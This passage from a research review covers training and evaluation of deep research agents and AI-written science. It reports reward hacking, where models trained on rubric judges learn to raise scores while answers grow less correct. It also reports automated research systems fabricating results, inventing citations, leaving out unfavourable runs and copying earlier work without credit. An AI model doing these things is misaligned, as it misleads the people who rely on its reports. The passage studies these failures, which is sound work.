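In tests by Zhan and colleagues, only 0.2% to 1.8% of the actions that agents planned were based on an earlier hallucination. Agents ignored parts of the user's request much more often, neglecting 4% to 28% of the stated requirements. Researchers often worry that one early error will corrupt everything after it, and Zhan and colleagues regard this as a major cause of failure. Although such errors were rare in their tests, a single one can still ruin a run.

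### Tracing errors to sub-agents

When several agents work on a report, a fact may pass through a search agent's summary and a researcher's notes before it reaches the lead agent. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors back through these steps in three open-source systems. An LLM judge compared each faulty sentence in a report with the material its writer had received. If the material didn't support the sentence, the judge classed the error as a hallucination by the writer. If it did, the judge checked whether the writer had relied on uncited material, left out the citations, or included too few of them. If the writer had made no mistake, the judge repeated the test on the agent that had supplied the material. On 50 sentences, this method gave the same verdict as people 76% of the time.

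The systems had very different weaknesses on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench:

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that their citations support | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors that began with the lead agent | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors that were hallucinations | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors were problems with citations rather than invented content. For AI-Q, about 41% of sentences lacked full support and roughly 31% of the errors were hallucinations, so about one sentence in eight may have been hallucinated. Zhan and colleagues found no support for a similar share of claims, 10% to 15%, although the methods differ. TrajectoryKit ran a small model in every role, and its lead agent often cited real sources for invented statistics. Its RACE score was still competitive with MS-Agent's, so a report can get a respectable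 score even if its citations are unreliable.

AI-Q's lead agent caused most of the system's final errors, although the agent that wrote research notes made mistakes more often. The lead agent made mistakes in 31% of sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the note-writing agent. Only 4% of extracts from single pages had problems, but errors were common when an agent had to combine several documents.

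Hirsch and colleagues used these results to make two separate changes to AI-Q. In one, they gave the lead agent extracts from the original pages instead of the research notes. In the other, they told it not to use uncited information. Each change raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70% on 50 tasks, with almost no effect on the RACE score. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the true gains could be noticeably smaller or larger.

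Giving the agent more text from each source also helps, at least with a small model. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) lengthened the extract from each retrieved source from 400 to 1,500 characters, and the share of supported claims rose from 45% to 58%. The agent still cited only about 40% of the papers it should have, because longer extracts don't add sources that the search missed.

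Checking a finished draft is another option, but the check has to establish where each claim came from. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined numbers in papers by agents that run their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A check only that each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

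An agent that reads the sources can do better. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a citation auditor tested on citations that its developers had deliberately pointed at the wrong paper. In all three repetitions, it caught every one of them and flagged none of the untouched citations. The test was small, and a citation to a paper that only partly supports the claim would probably be harder to catch.

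## Training experiments: turning a standard of success into a reward

When developers use answer keys and rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, the agent learns whatever raises its score, so a measure good enough for comparing agents may not be good enough for training them. Training experiments are also relevant to the idea that agents progress faster on work that is easier to check.

### Learning from a group of attempts

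A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts each question several times, and the software compares the attempts with one another. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

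Here $R_i$ is the attempt's reward. The update raises the probability of every token the model wrote in that attempt if the advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Other terms in the method limit how much one update can change the model.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts to identify the bridge engineer from the four clues, and only the first gives the right name. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each failed one has an advantage of about −0.58. The update therefore makes the first attempt's searches and reasoning more likely and those of the other three less likely.

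GRPO doesn't identify which steps mattered. If a failed attempt contained forty good searches and one misread page, the update discourages all forty. This evens out only over many questions, because good searches turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

Now suppose all four attempts fail. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The agent may have read hundreds of pages, but it learns nothing from them. It also learns nothing if all four attempts succeed. If the agent has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, the chance that four independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

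$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that a group of four is useful |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 34% |

Developers therefore have to match the difficulty of the questions to the agent's ability, and make them harder as it improves. Larger groups help with hard questions. With 16 attempts, a question that the agent gets right 2% of the time gives a useful group 28% of the time, but this takes four times as much compute.

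### Text the agent didn't write

Most of the text in a search agent's trajectory comes from outside the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, found that tool output made up more than 85% of the tokens in runs by several Qwen models. If the training update covered those tokens, it would mostly teach the model to reproduce, or avoid reproducing, the wording of web pages, and it would penalise the text of a good page when the agent later gave a wrong answer.

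Search-R1, an early search agent from 2025 that learned on a stored copy of Wikipedia, avoided this by masking retrieved text from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The model still reads the text, but the software skips those tokens when it calculates the update. The same rule applies when a model learns by imitating recorded runs. If $M$ is the set of positions where the model's own tokens appear, the loss is

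$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{t \in M} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to token $y_t$ after everything before it, including the retrieved pages.

### Manufacturing hard questions

Writing questions by hand, as people did for BrowseComp, would be slow and expensive for a training set. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that writes similar questions. Bathys is a pair of open search agents, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, released in November 2026.

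Like BrowseComp's writers, the software works backwards from an answer. In one example, the question asks for the release year of a film with three actors: one who played Ivan Locke in *Locke*, one who played Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour*, and one who played Charlie Croker in the 1969 film *The Italian Job*. The agent first has to identify them as Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. Any two of them have appeared together in several films:

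| Actors | Some films that fit |
|---|---|
| Hardy and Oldman | *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* (2011), *Lawless* (2012), *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012), *Child 44* (2015) |
| Hardy and Caine | *Inception* (2010), *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012) |
| Oldman and Caine | *Batman Begins* (2005), *The Dark Knight* (2008), *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012) |
| All three | *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012) |

Let $C_i$ be the set of films that fit clue $i$, $t$ the intended film, and $f$ the function that gives a film's release year. The software accepts a set of clues only if

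$$|f(C_i \cap C_j)| \ge 2 \text{ for every pair}, \qquad \bigcap_i C_i = \{t\}$$

So each pair of clues has to leave at least two possible years, while all the clues together leave one film. An agent that ignores a clue will often, but not always, get the wrong year. If it ignores the clue about Caine and settles on *Lawless*, it gets full marks despite choosing the wrong film, because 2012 is still the correct year.

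The software then makes the question harder by replacing names with descriptions and exact dates with ranges. Two agents with web access check the result. One attempts the question repeatedly, and the question passes only if the agent's success rate is below a set threshold. The other looks for other answers that fit the question. If a question fails, the software adds a missing detail or weakens a clue that gives too much away, then tries again. The agents may miss some answers, so a few questions may still have a second correct one.

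*SearchArt* (2026), from Huawei Cloud, describes a different way to stop an agent from answering from memory. Its software picks obscure people, places and things with few links in a graph built from Wikipedia, then has an agent search the web for uncommon facts about them. It favours questions whose evidence is spread over many pages, because even a complicated question is easy if one page fully answers it. The resulting 27-billion-parameter agent scored 70.1% on BrowseComp.

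### How Bathys learned to search

Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained Bathys in three steps. They first fine-tuned it on complete runs by stronger models, after removing runs with repetitive searches or answers that the evidence didn't support. Next they applied Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), using runs labelled desirable or undesirable. The undesirable runs included those in which a model settled too early on a candidate or kept searching after it had enough evidence. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on new attempts.

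On BrowseComp, the 9-billion-parameter model rose from 18.3% before this training to 66.5% after it, and the 27-billion-parameter model rose from 52.0% to 80.5%. The final scores also reflect an extra procedure in which the model checks its own run and tries again if the check fails, so the rise can't be attributed to training alone.

The team also tested the stages without that procedure on a sample of 200 questions. The smaller model already scored 53.5% after the first step, imitating stronger models, so that step probably produced most of its gain. KTO added 3.5 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger one. Those gains amount to only seven and three questions, so they could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning then raised the larger model from 66.5% to 75.5%.

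Much of that last gain may have come from learning to finish runs. Before reinforcement learning, the larger model completed 73.5% of its 200 runs, and many of the rest ran out of time. Afterwards it completed 94%, which is 41 more runs, and got 18 more answers right. Better time management could therefore account for the whole improvement, even if the agent got no better at finding evidence.

### Runs longer than the context window

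When a run exceeds the context window, the harness condenses the history and the agent continues from the condensed version. Because the agent's later choices depend on that version, not the full history, the training software has to save it and use it when calculating the update for the next segment of the run.

The segments also need the right weights. Suppose a model writes 8,000 tokens before the harness condenses the history and 2,000 afterwards. If the software averages each segment separately, a token in the second segment counts four times as much as one in the first. Runs that the harness splits more often also count for more. The method that Bathys uses, CM-GSPO, corrects this by multiplying the advantage in each segment by that segment's share of the run:

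$$A_k = \frac{L_k}{L} A, \qquad \text{so each token has weight} \quad \frac{1}{L_k} \times \frac{L_k}{L} = \frac{1}{L}$$

Here $L_k$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in segment $k$ and $L$ is the number in the whole run. In the example, each token has a weight of 1/10,000. CM-GSPO builds on GSPO, a method similar to GRPO that compares the old and new models' probabilities over a whole stretch of text instead of token by token.

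The larger Bathys model's scores show how much these details matter:

| Training | BrowseComp sample | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | Seal-0 (conflicting sources) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.5% | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| GSPO without condensing | 66.0% | 65.7% | 43.2% |
| GSPO with condensing | 64.0% | 59.9% | 42.3% |
| CM-GSPO | 75.5% | 72.0% | 62.2% |

Two of the three kinds of reinforcement learning made the agent worse on every test, even though the training questions had known answers. The third, CM-GSPO, raised scores on two of these tests but lowered the score on the Chinese one. It differs from ordinary GSPO in more than the weights, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

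Removing old material from the context can also hurt a strong agent. In tests on BrowseComp-Plus, Zhang, Xu and colleagues hid all but the five most recent tool results. This raised one 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 62.9% to 74.6%, but lowered Tongyi DeepResearch's from 80.7% to 79.6%. A model that already ignores irrelevant pages gains little from having them hidden, and it may lose evidence it would have used.

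### Practising on a stored copy of the web

In reinforcement learning, a single attempt can involve more than 100 searches and a training run about 10 million. These figures come from *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December 2026 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Commercial search engines charge for those searches. They also limit how many a customer can make per second, so adding more computers eventually stops making training faster.

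In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues moved the searching onto their own machines. They started with a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or users' questions. A deep research agent explored the collection from each seed, then wrote a question and a way to grade the answer. The software also predicted what an agent would search for when answering the question, downloaded the matching web pages once, and added them to the collection. The team built environments this way for general web search, financial filings and scientific literature.

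Search fees for training fell from $4,548 on the live web to $17.52, and the time spent waiting for search results fell from an average of 186 seconds per attempt to 0.8. These savings made longer attempts practical. The agent could make up to 150 tool calls per attempt with a context window of 128,000 tokens, while earlier open agents trained with windows of 16,000 to 64,000.

The agent's skills carried over to the live web. Across the three kinds of task, the model trained in simulation averaged 38.2%, compared with 35.4% for a model trained on the live web and 27.5% for the untrained model. Earlier projects had found that agents trained on local collections did worse on the real web, so the team's choice of documents may matter. With the same training questions, adding the predicted pages worked better than using a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

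An agent trained with a weaker search engine learned to search more persistently and did better on the live web than one trained with a stronger search engine. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, a stronger search engine helped agents during the test, so the search engine that is best for training may not be the best one to use afterward.

The finished agent, DR-Tulu2-4B, has 4 billion parameters and learned without imitating a stronger model. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, about half the leading agents' scores. Across ten benchmarks, it averaged 49.3, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open deep research agent, and came within 0.9 points of a general model almost 100 times its size.

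Calling this environment a "simulation" is slightly misleading, because the agent searches real pages and so its practice is close to the real task. A computer model of a battery leaves out much more of what happens in a real one, and an agent trained to design additives in such a model might learn to exploit the model's errors. The result for web search therefore isn't strong evidence that agents can learn laboratory science in simulation.

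### Rewards from rubrics

When agents practise writing reports, the rubric score becomes the reward. This helps GRPO because a report that meets some of the criteria gets partial credit, so four reports will rarely have identical scores, whereas four failed searches all get zero. But GRPO also magnifies small differences. If a judge gives four reports 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, their advantages are the same as for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the extra 0.01 was a grading error, the model learns from it as strongly as it would from a real success among three failures.

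Training needs far more rubrics than experts can write, so language models produce most of them. A model that writes criteria from memory tends to produce ones about general virtues such as clarity. Mei, Gu and colleagues instead have an agent research the question first to collect facts and common mistakes, and then turn its notes into yes-or-no criteria. The reward is the share of criteria the answer meets. In Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, the criteria come from published review articles. Software then checks whether other web pages support each required fact, so the agent isn't penalised for missing something it couldn't have found.

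Rubrics can also change during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* describes the first DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent whose rubrics incorporate new information from its searches and differences between its answers. A criterion that every answer meets is useless for comparing them, so the rubric has to change as the agent improves.

This training seems to work. Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B*, the model's release page, gives an average score over seven benchmarks of 56.0 before rubric training and 63.7 after it. Scores rose from 39.0 to 45.4 on DeepResearch Bench and from 38.1 to 52.8 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions graded with rubrics. The score on SimpleQA, which tests short facts, barely changed. But Ai2's *DR Tulu SFT 8B*, the page for the model before rubric training, lists different final scores for what appears to be the same agent. There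 the average is 61.5, HealthBench rises by only 5.6 points and SimpleQA rises by 4.6. It is therefore more certain that the training improved scores overall than that it mainly improved long answers.

Mei, Gu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on 1,000 examples, compared with 25,000 for DR Tulu. It scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearch Bench, beating DR Tulu in their tests. However, Ai2's two pages report different scores for DR Tulu, 71.1 and 75.7 on ResearchQA and 41.8 and 45.4 on DeepResearch Bench. The new agent's scores fall between these, so it is safer to conclude that good rubrics can greatly reduce the data needed than that the agent is better than DR Tulu.

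### Learning to please the judge

A rubric score is a stand-in for quality, and a model can raise it without writing better answers. This is called reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score $J$ as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a tendency to score long answers higher, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Training raises $J$, so if adding length is easier than adding insight, the model may raise $B$ while real quality stays the same or falls.

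Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Greater strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores throughout, but not why its scores fell while the training judge's rose.

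In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes of reward hacking, one of which is a judge that misapplies the rubric. They measured the share of criteria with newly gained credit that three stronger models all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as passing a criterion that required two facts when the answer contained only one.

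The other cause is the rubric itself, which a better judge doesn't fix. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the strong models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete than the original's, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

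A probable reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted material. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should contain, but almost certainly not every way it could mislead. Both experiments used answers to medical and science questions rather than long research reports, which probably give a model even more room to add material that meets a criterion without helping the reader.

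Yang, Guo and colleagues partly remedied the problem by randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer in a group so that the comparison stayed fair. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's average score on science questions by up to 7 points. But the score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. The peaks were similar with and without the change, so stopping training at the right time would have helped more.

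It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training judge's score keeps going up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it is affordable for occasional checks but not for every attempt. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of when the panel's score peaked. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

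### Does cheap checking explain the order?

These experiments offer some evidence that agents improve first where success is easy to check. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* notes that most open agents train on short questions with easily verified answers, and that this method doesn't extend to realistic long reports. Software can also generate these short questions in large numbers. Agents that practice search more than report writing would be better at search, even if reports weren't inherently harder.

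Mahmoud and colleagues provide the best evidence that the check itself matters. They trained the same model on the same medical questions and changed only the judge. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. The weaker judge was cheaper, however, and training an agent requires a check that is both cheap enough to use thousands of times and hard to fool. An answer key for a short question comes close, although an agent can still guess or find a leaked answer. The same reasoning would favour mathematics, where a proof checker can verify a result.

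Even when results are easy to check, the attempts must also be quick and inexpensive, which is why the fall in search costs for DR Tulu 2 matters. Measuring how much capacity a battery cell has kept is quick, but someone has to charge the cell hundreds of times first, and a group of 16 attempts at a single question would need 16 sets of cells. The model must also succeed occasionally, because if it always fails, even a perfect check gives every attempt a reward of zero and the model has no success to learn from.

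Training on one kind of task can also improve performance on another. DR Tulu 2's training on science and finance improved its scores outside those fields. The first DR Tulu's rubric training raised its score on WebWalker, a test of finding answers by navigating websites, from 31.9 to about 39, according to both of Ai2's pages. Agents may therefore get better at work that is hard to check by training on related tasks. This makes the explanation harder to test, because progress on reports could come from training on search, and progress on search could come from training on reports.

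None of these experiments compares one model's progress at search, reports and science after equal amounts of practice at each, so they can't show how much of the progression from one to the next comes from how easily results can be checked. Developers' neglect of reports can't explain the whole difference either, since OpenAI trained even its first deep research agent partly on tasks with rubrics.

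## Blinded comparisons of AI and human research ideas and papers

Automated science, the third stage, starts with an idea. A new idea can't be checked against a known answer, and the quickest way to judge one is to ask experts. Experts may rate an idea higher or lower if they know a machine produced it, so careful studies hide the source.

### Rating ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran a blinded comparison in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They paid 49 researchers to write one idea each on one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias in language models. For each human idea, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. The agent retrieved papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. One of the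 researchers also picked ideas by hand from the agent's output to form a third set.

Everyone followed the same template, and a language model rewrote every idea in the same style. In a small check, experts then guessed the source correctly only half the time. In the main study, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10:

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by a researcher |
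|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored 0.8 points higher in novelty, a moderate effect of about 0.45 standard deviations. The difference remained when the team averaged the reviews of each idea, and when they compared scores from the same reviewer. The AI ideas' lead in excitement was less certain. The differences in the other three rows could be due to chance, except for the higher overall score of the hand-picked ideas, which was significant in two of three tests.

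The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study therefore compared typical human ideas with the best of thousands from the agent, although only about 200 of the agent's 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct. Reviewers also barely agreed. When the team split them into two groups, the groups agreed 56% of the time on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom, compared with 50% for guessing and 72% for papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

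### Carrying out the ideas

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. Each chose preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without being told its source. They spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

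| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by between 1 and 2 points on every measure. The human ideas' scores fell by 0.6 points on the overall measure and hardly at all on the other three. The difference between these declines was statistically significant on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, those final gaps could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but much weaker evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

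Luck may also explain part of the fall. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had scored about half a point above the original study's average for AI ideas on expected effectiveness, while the human ideas had scored about 0.3 points below average. If the AI ideas had happened to get generous reviewers and the human ideas harsh ones, a second review would have removed up to about 0.75 points of the 1.8-point difference in effectiveness anyway, leaving at least about one point unexplained by luck.

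Ratings of an idea mislead mainly because reviewers have to imagine the results. Several reviewers wrote that an idea would deserve publication if the experiments worked, and scored it roughly as if they would. Reviewers of the finished projects could see when a method had barely beaten a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements, which few reviewers of the ideas had mentioned. In the original study, the overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility, so reviewers barely marked down impractical ideas.

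Some AI proposals also included work that was impractical to carry out. One planned to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to assess a model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a potentially major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations in six AI ideas and no human ideas, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

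An agent trained on such ratings would probably learn to sound exciting, much as models trained with weak judges learned to please the judge.

### Newer models

Both experiments tested a model from 2024. Studies from 2026 use newer models, but they don't replicate the execution experiment because they compare proposals with human papers instead of having someone spend 100 hours carrying out each idea.

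The largest of these studies, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the literature of four AI research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with the papers people published in those areas in 2026. Software split each idea into five parts, including the problem and the proposed approach, and measured how much of the human papers the proposals matched. Human papers matched one another by only 11% to 14%, and the AI proposals matched them by 18% of that amount on average. The proposals matched problems and motivations much more often than concrete approaches. The six models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest current models might do better.

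Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared AI ideas with the choices made in human papers and found a full match for 24% of items about the research problem, but only 5% of items in each of the other categories. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that became prominent in a field the following year, while human papers that built on the same earlier work covered 36.5%.

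A low match could be a good sign, because a brilliant new idea would match nothing. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having experts review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and trailed most in expected success. The proposals that no human paper resembled did worst, so most of them were probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. This seems to reverse the 2024 result, in which AI ideas did at least as well as human ones on expected effectiveness. But the human ideas were also much stronger here, since researchers had chosen to pursue them and had turned them into papers.

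### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

Some systems carry out their own ideas. The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, does machine-learning research, where a computer can run most experiments. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe one version that extends code written by people and another that starts from nothing. The second works like this:

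1. **Idea.** Given a broad theme, a language model writes proposals, each with a research problem, a method and a predicted result. It searches academic databases for similar work and revises the proposals to avoid repeating it.
2. **Code.** Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and a program for an experiment, and the software runs it for up to an hour. If the program crashes, the system records the error. If it finishes, a model that can read images checks the graphs for faults such as missing labels.
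3. **Experiments.** Each attempt becomes a point in a tree. The system either repairs a faulty attempt or improves a working one, with GPT-4o choosing the most promising. It does this in four rounds: get a prototype working, tune its settings, run the main experiments, and remove parts of the method to see which matter. The best attempt from each round starts the next.
4. **Writing.** A model turns the notes and graphs into a conference-style paper, searches for related work and adds citations.
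5. **Review.** Another model writes five reviews of the paper and then combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

A run takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. According to Kong and colleagues, the original AI Scientist produced papers for about $15 each.

Step 3 carries a risk of selective reporting. If a system tries many versions and keeps the one with the best results, that version may have done well by chance. The AI Scientist partly guards against this by repeating experiments with different random seeds and reporting the average and spread of the results.

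### The workshop trial

Sakana tested the system at an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep learning ideas that hadn't worked as hoped. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three AI-written papers, which were among the 43 that reviewers assessed. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, while the other two papers fell below it.

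The team withdrew the paper, as it had planned to do whatever the outcome. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* acknowledges that the paper never went through the final stage of review, when the organisers could still have rejected it.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three ordinary submissions each had a 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, and two or three would get in 78% of the time. One acceptance out of three is therefore consistent with papers of ordinary workshop quality or worse. People also chose the three papers by filtering the system's output at every stage for relevance, working code and correct formatting. Lu and colleagues reply that the system would have produced the same papers without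 this filtering, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that an AI wrote the paper, but it does not show how good a typical paper was. The team's own reviewers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

*Nature* published the work in March 2026. According to an editorial in the newspaper The Point, peer review led the team to describe more of the system's weaknesses and tone down its claim to have automated the whole research process. The listed weaknesses include naive ideas, code that doesn't implement the idea properly, and inaccurate citations.

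### Papers in bulk

One way to avoid selecting the best papers is to publish everything. The company Analemma did this with FARS, a system with separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing. The run started on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which describes software for supervising such systems. FARS had written 100 papers after 228 hours. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full run produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each.

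People gave FARS nine starting topics in AI research, but more than half of its papers were on other topics that it found on its own. Each paper tests one narrow hypothesis. If the main experiment fails, the system can write up the negative result.

Analemma recruited volunteers to review the papers on ICLR's scale, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. They wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. The average score was 3.2 and the highest was 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but only two of those were among the 95 papers with more than one review. Reviewers rated presentation (2.5 out of 4) higher than soundness (2.2) or contribution (2.0), and 93% of reviews criticised the experiments, most often for testing too few datasets or settings.

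The reviewers knew that an AI had written every paper, so this wasn't a blinded comparison. They also had no human papers to compare them with, and the named reviewers include two of the system's developers. They were told not to penalise short papers, which probably raised the scores, though knowing that an AI wrote the papers may have lowered them. Even so, the results are more informative about ordinary output than Sakana's three chosen papers are.

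### Fabrication and copying

FARS's reviewers could also check each paper against its code, logs and raw data. They recorded integrity violations in 39 of the 140 papers, or 28%. Out of 282 reviews, 21 described fabricated results, 22 described methods or comparisons that didn't exist as reported, and 16 described invented citations. The most common complaint, in 64 reviews, was a badly designed experiment, such as one that made an unfair comparison or left out runs with unfavourable results.

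Tang and colleagues point out that the violations were concentrated in the weakest papers. Reviewers recorded them in 44% of reviews with a score of 0 and only 2% of those with a score of 6. This offers limited reassurance, because a reviewer who finds invented results will naturally give a low score. One of the three papers the team presents as representative scored 6, 6 and 4, yet one of its reviewers raised integrity concerns after looking at the files. A reviewer with only the finished paper would probably have missed many of these problems.

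Copying is harder to find, because a reviewer has to know the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from the agent that Si and colleagues had built, four proposals that the same team had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist. In 12 of the 50 (24%), either the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, or much of it combined two or three papers without credit. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed all 12 cases. The share was 36% when it included cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach those researchers.

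The confirmed cases included two of the four published examples and three of the ten papers by The AI Scientist. The agent's own check for copying, which searched for similar papers and had a model compare them, removed only about 1% of proposals.

The 24% figure may be too high, because the experts were told to suspect copying and researchers may be quick to agree that someone has copied them. It could also be too low, because the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources. Human proposals also borrow from earlier work, but the experts examined none, so there is no human rate for comparison. These judgements are easier to dispute than a novelty score because anyone can compare the documents with the earlier papers.

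This finding changes how we should read the high novelty ratings from 2024. An idea can look new because the reviewer hasn't read the paper it came from, or because other researchers had good reasons not to try it. Neither is the kind of novelty science needs, and an expert with half an hour may not be able to tell the difference. FARS's reviewers mentioned false novelty in only 5 of 282 reviews. That may be because FARS copies less than the older systems, but reviewers also probably find less copying when they aren't specifically looking for it.

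### Automated reviewers

Human reviewers can't keep up with systems like these. FARS wrote its papers in two and a half weeks, and 26 of them still had no reviews after a three-week review period. Developers therefore use language models as reviewers, both to compare systems and to decide which ideas an agent should pursue.

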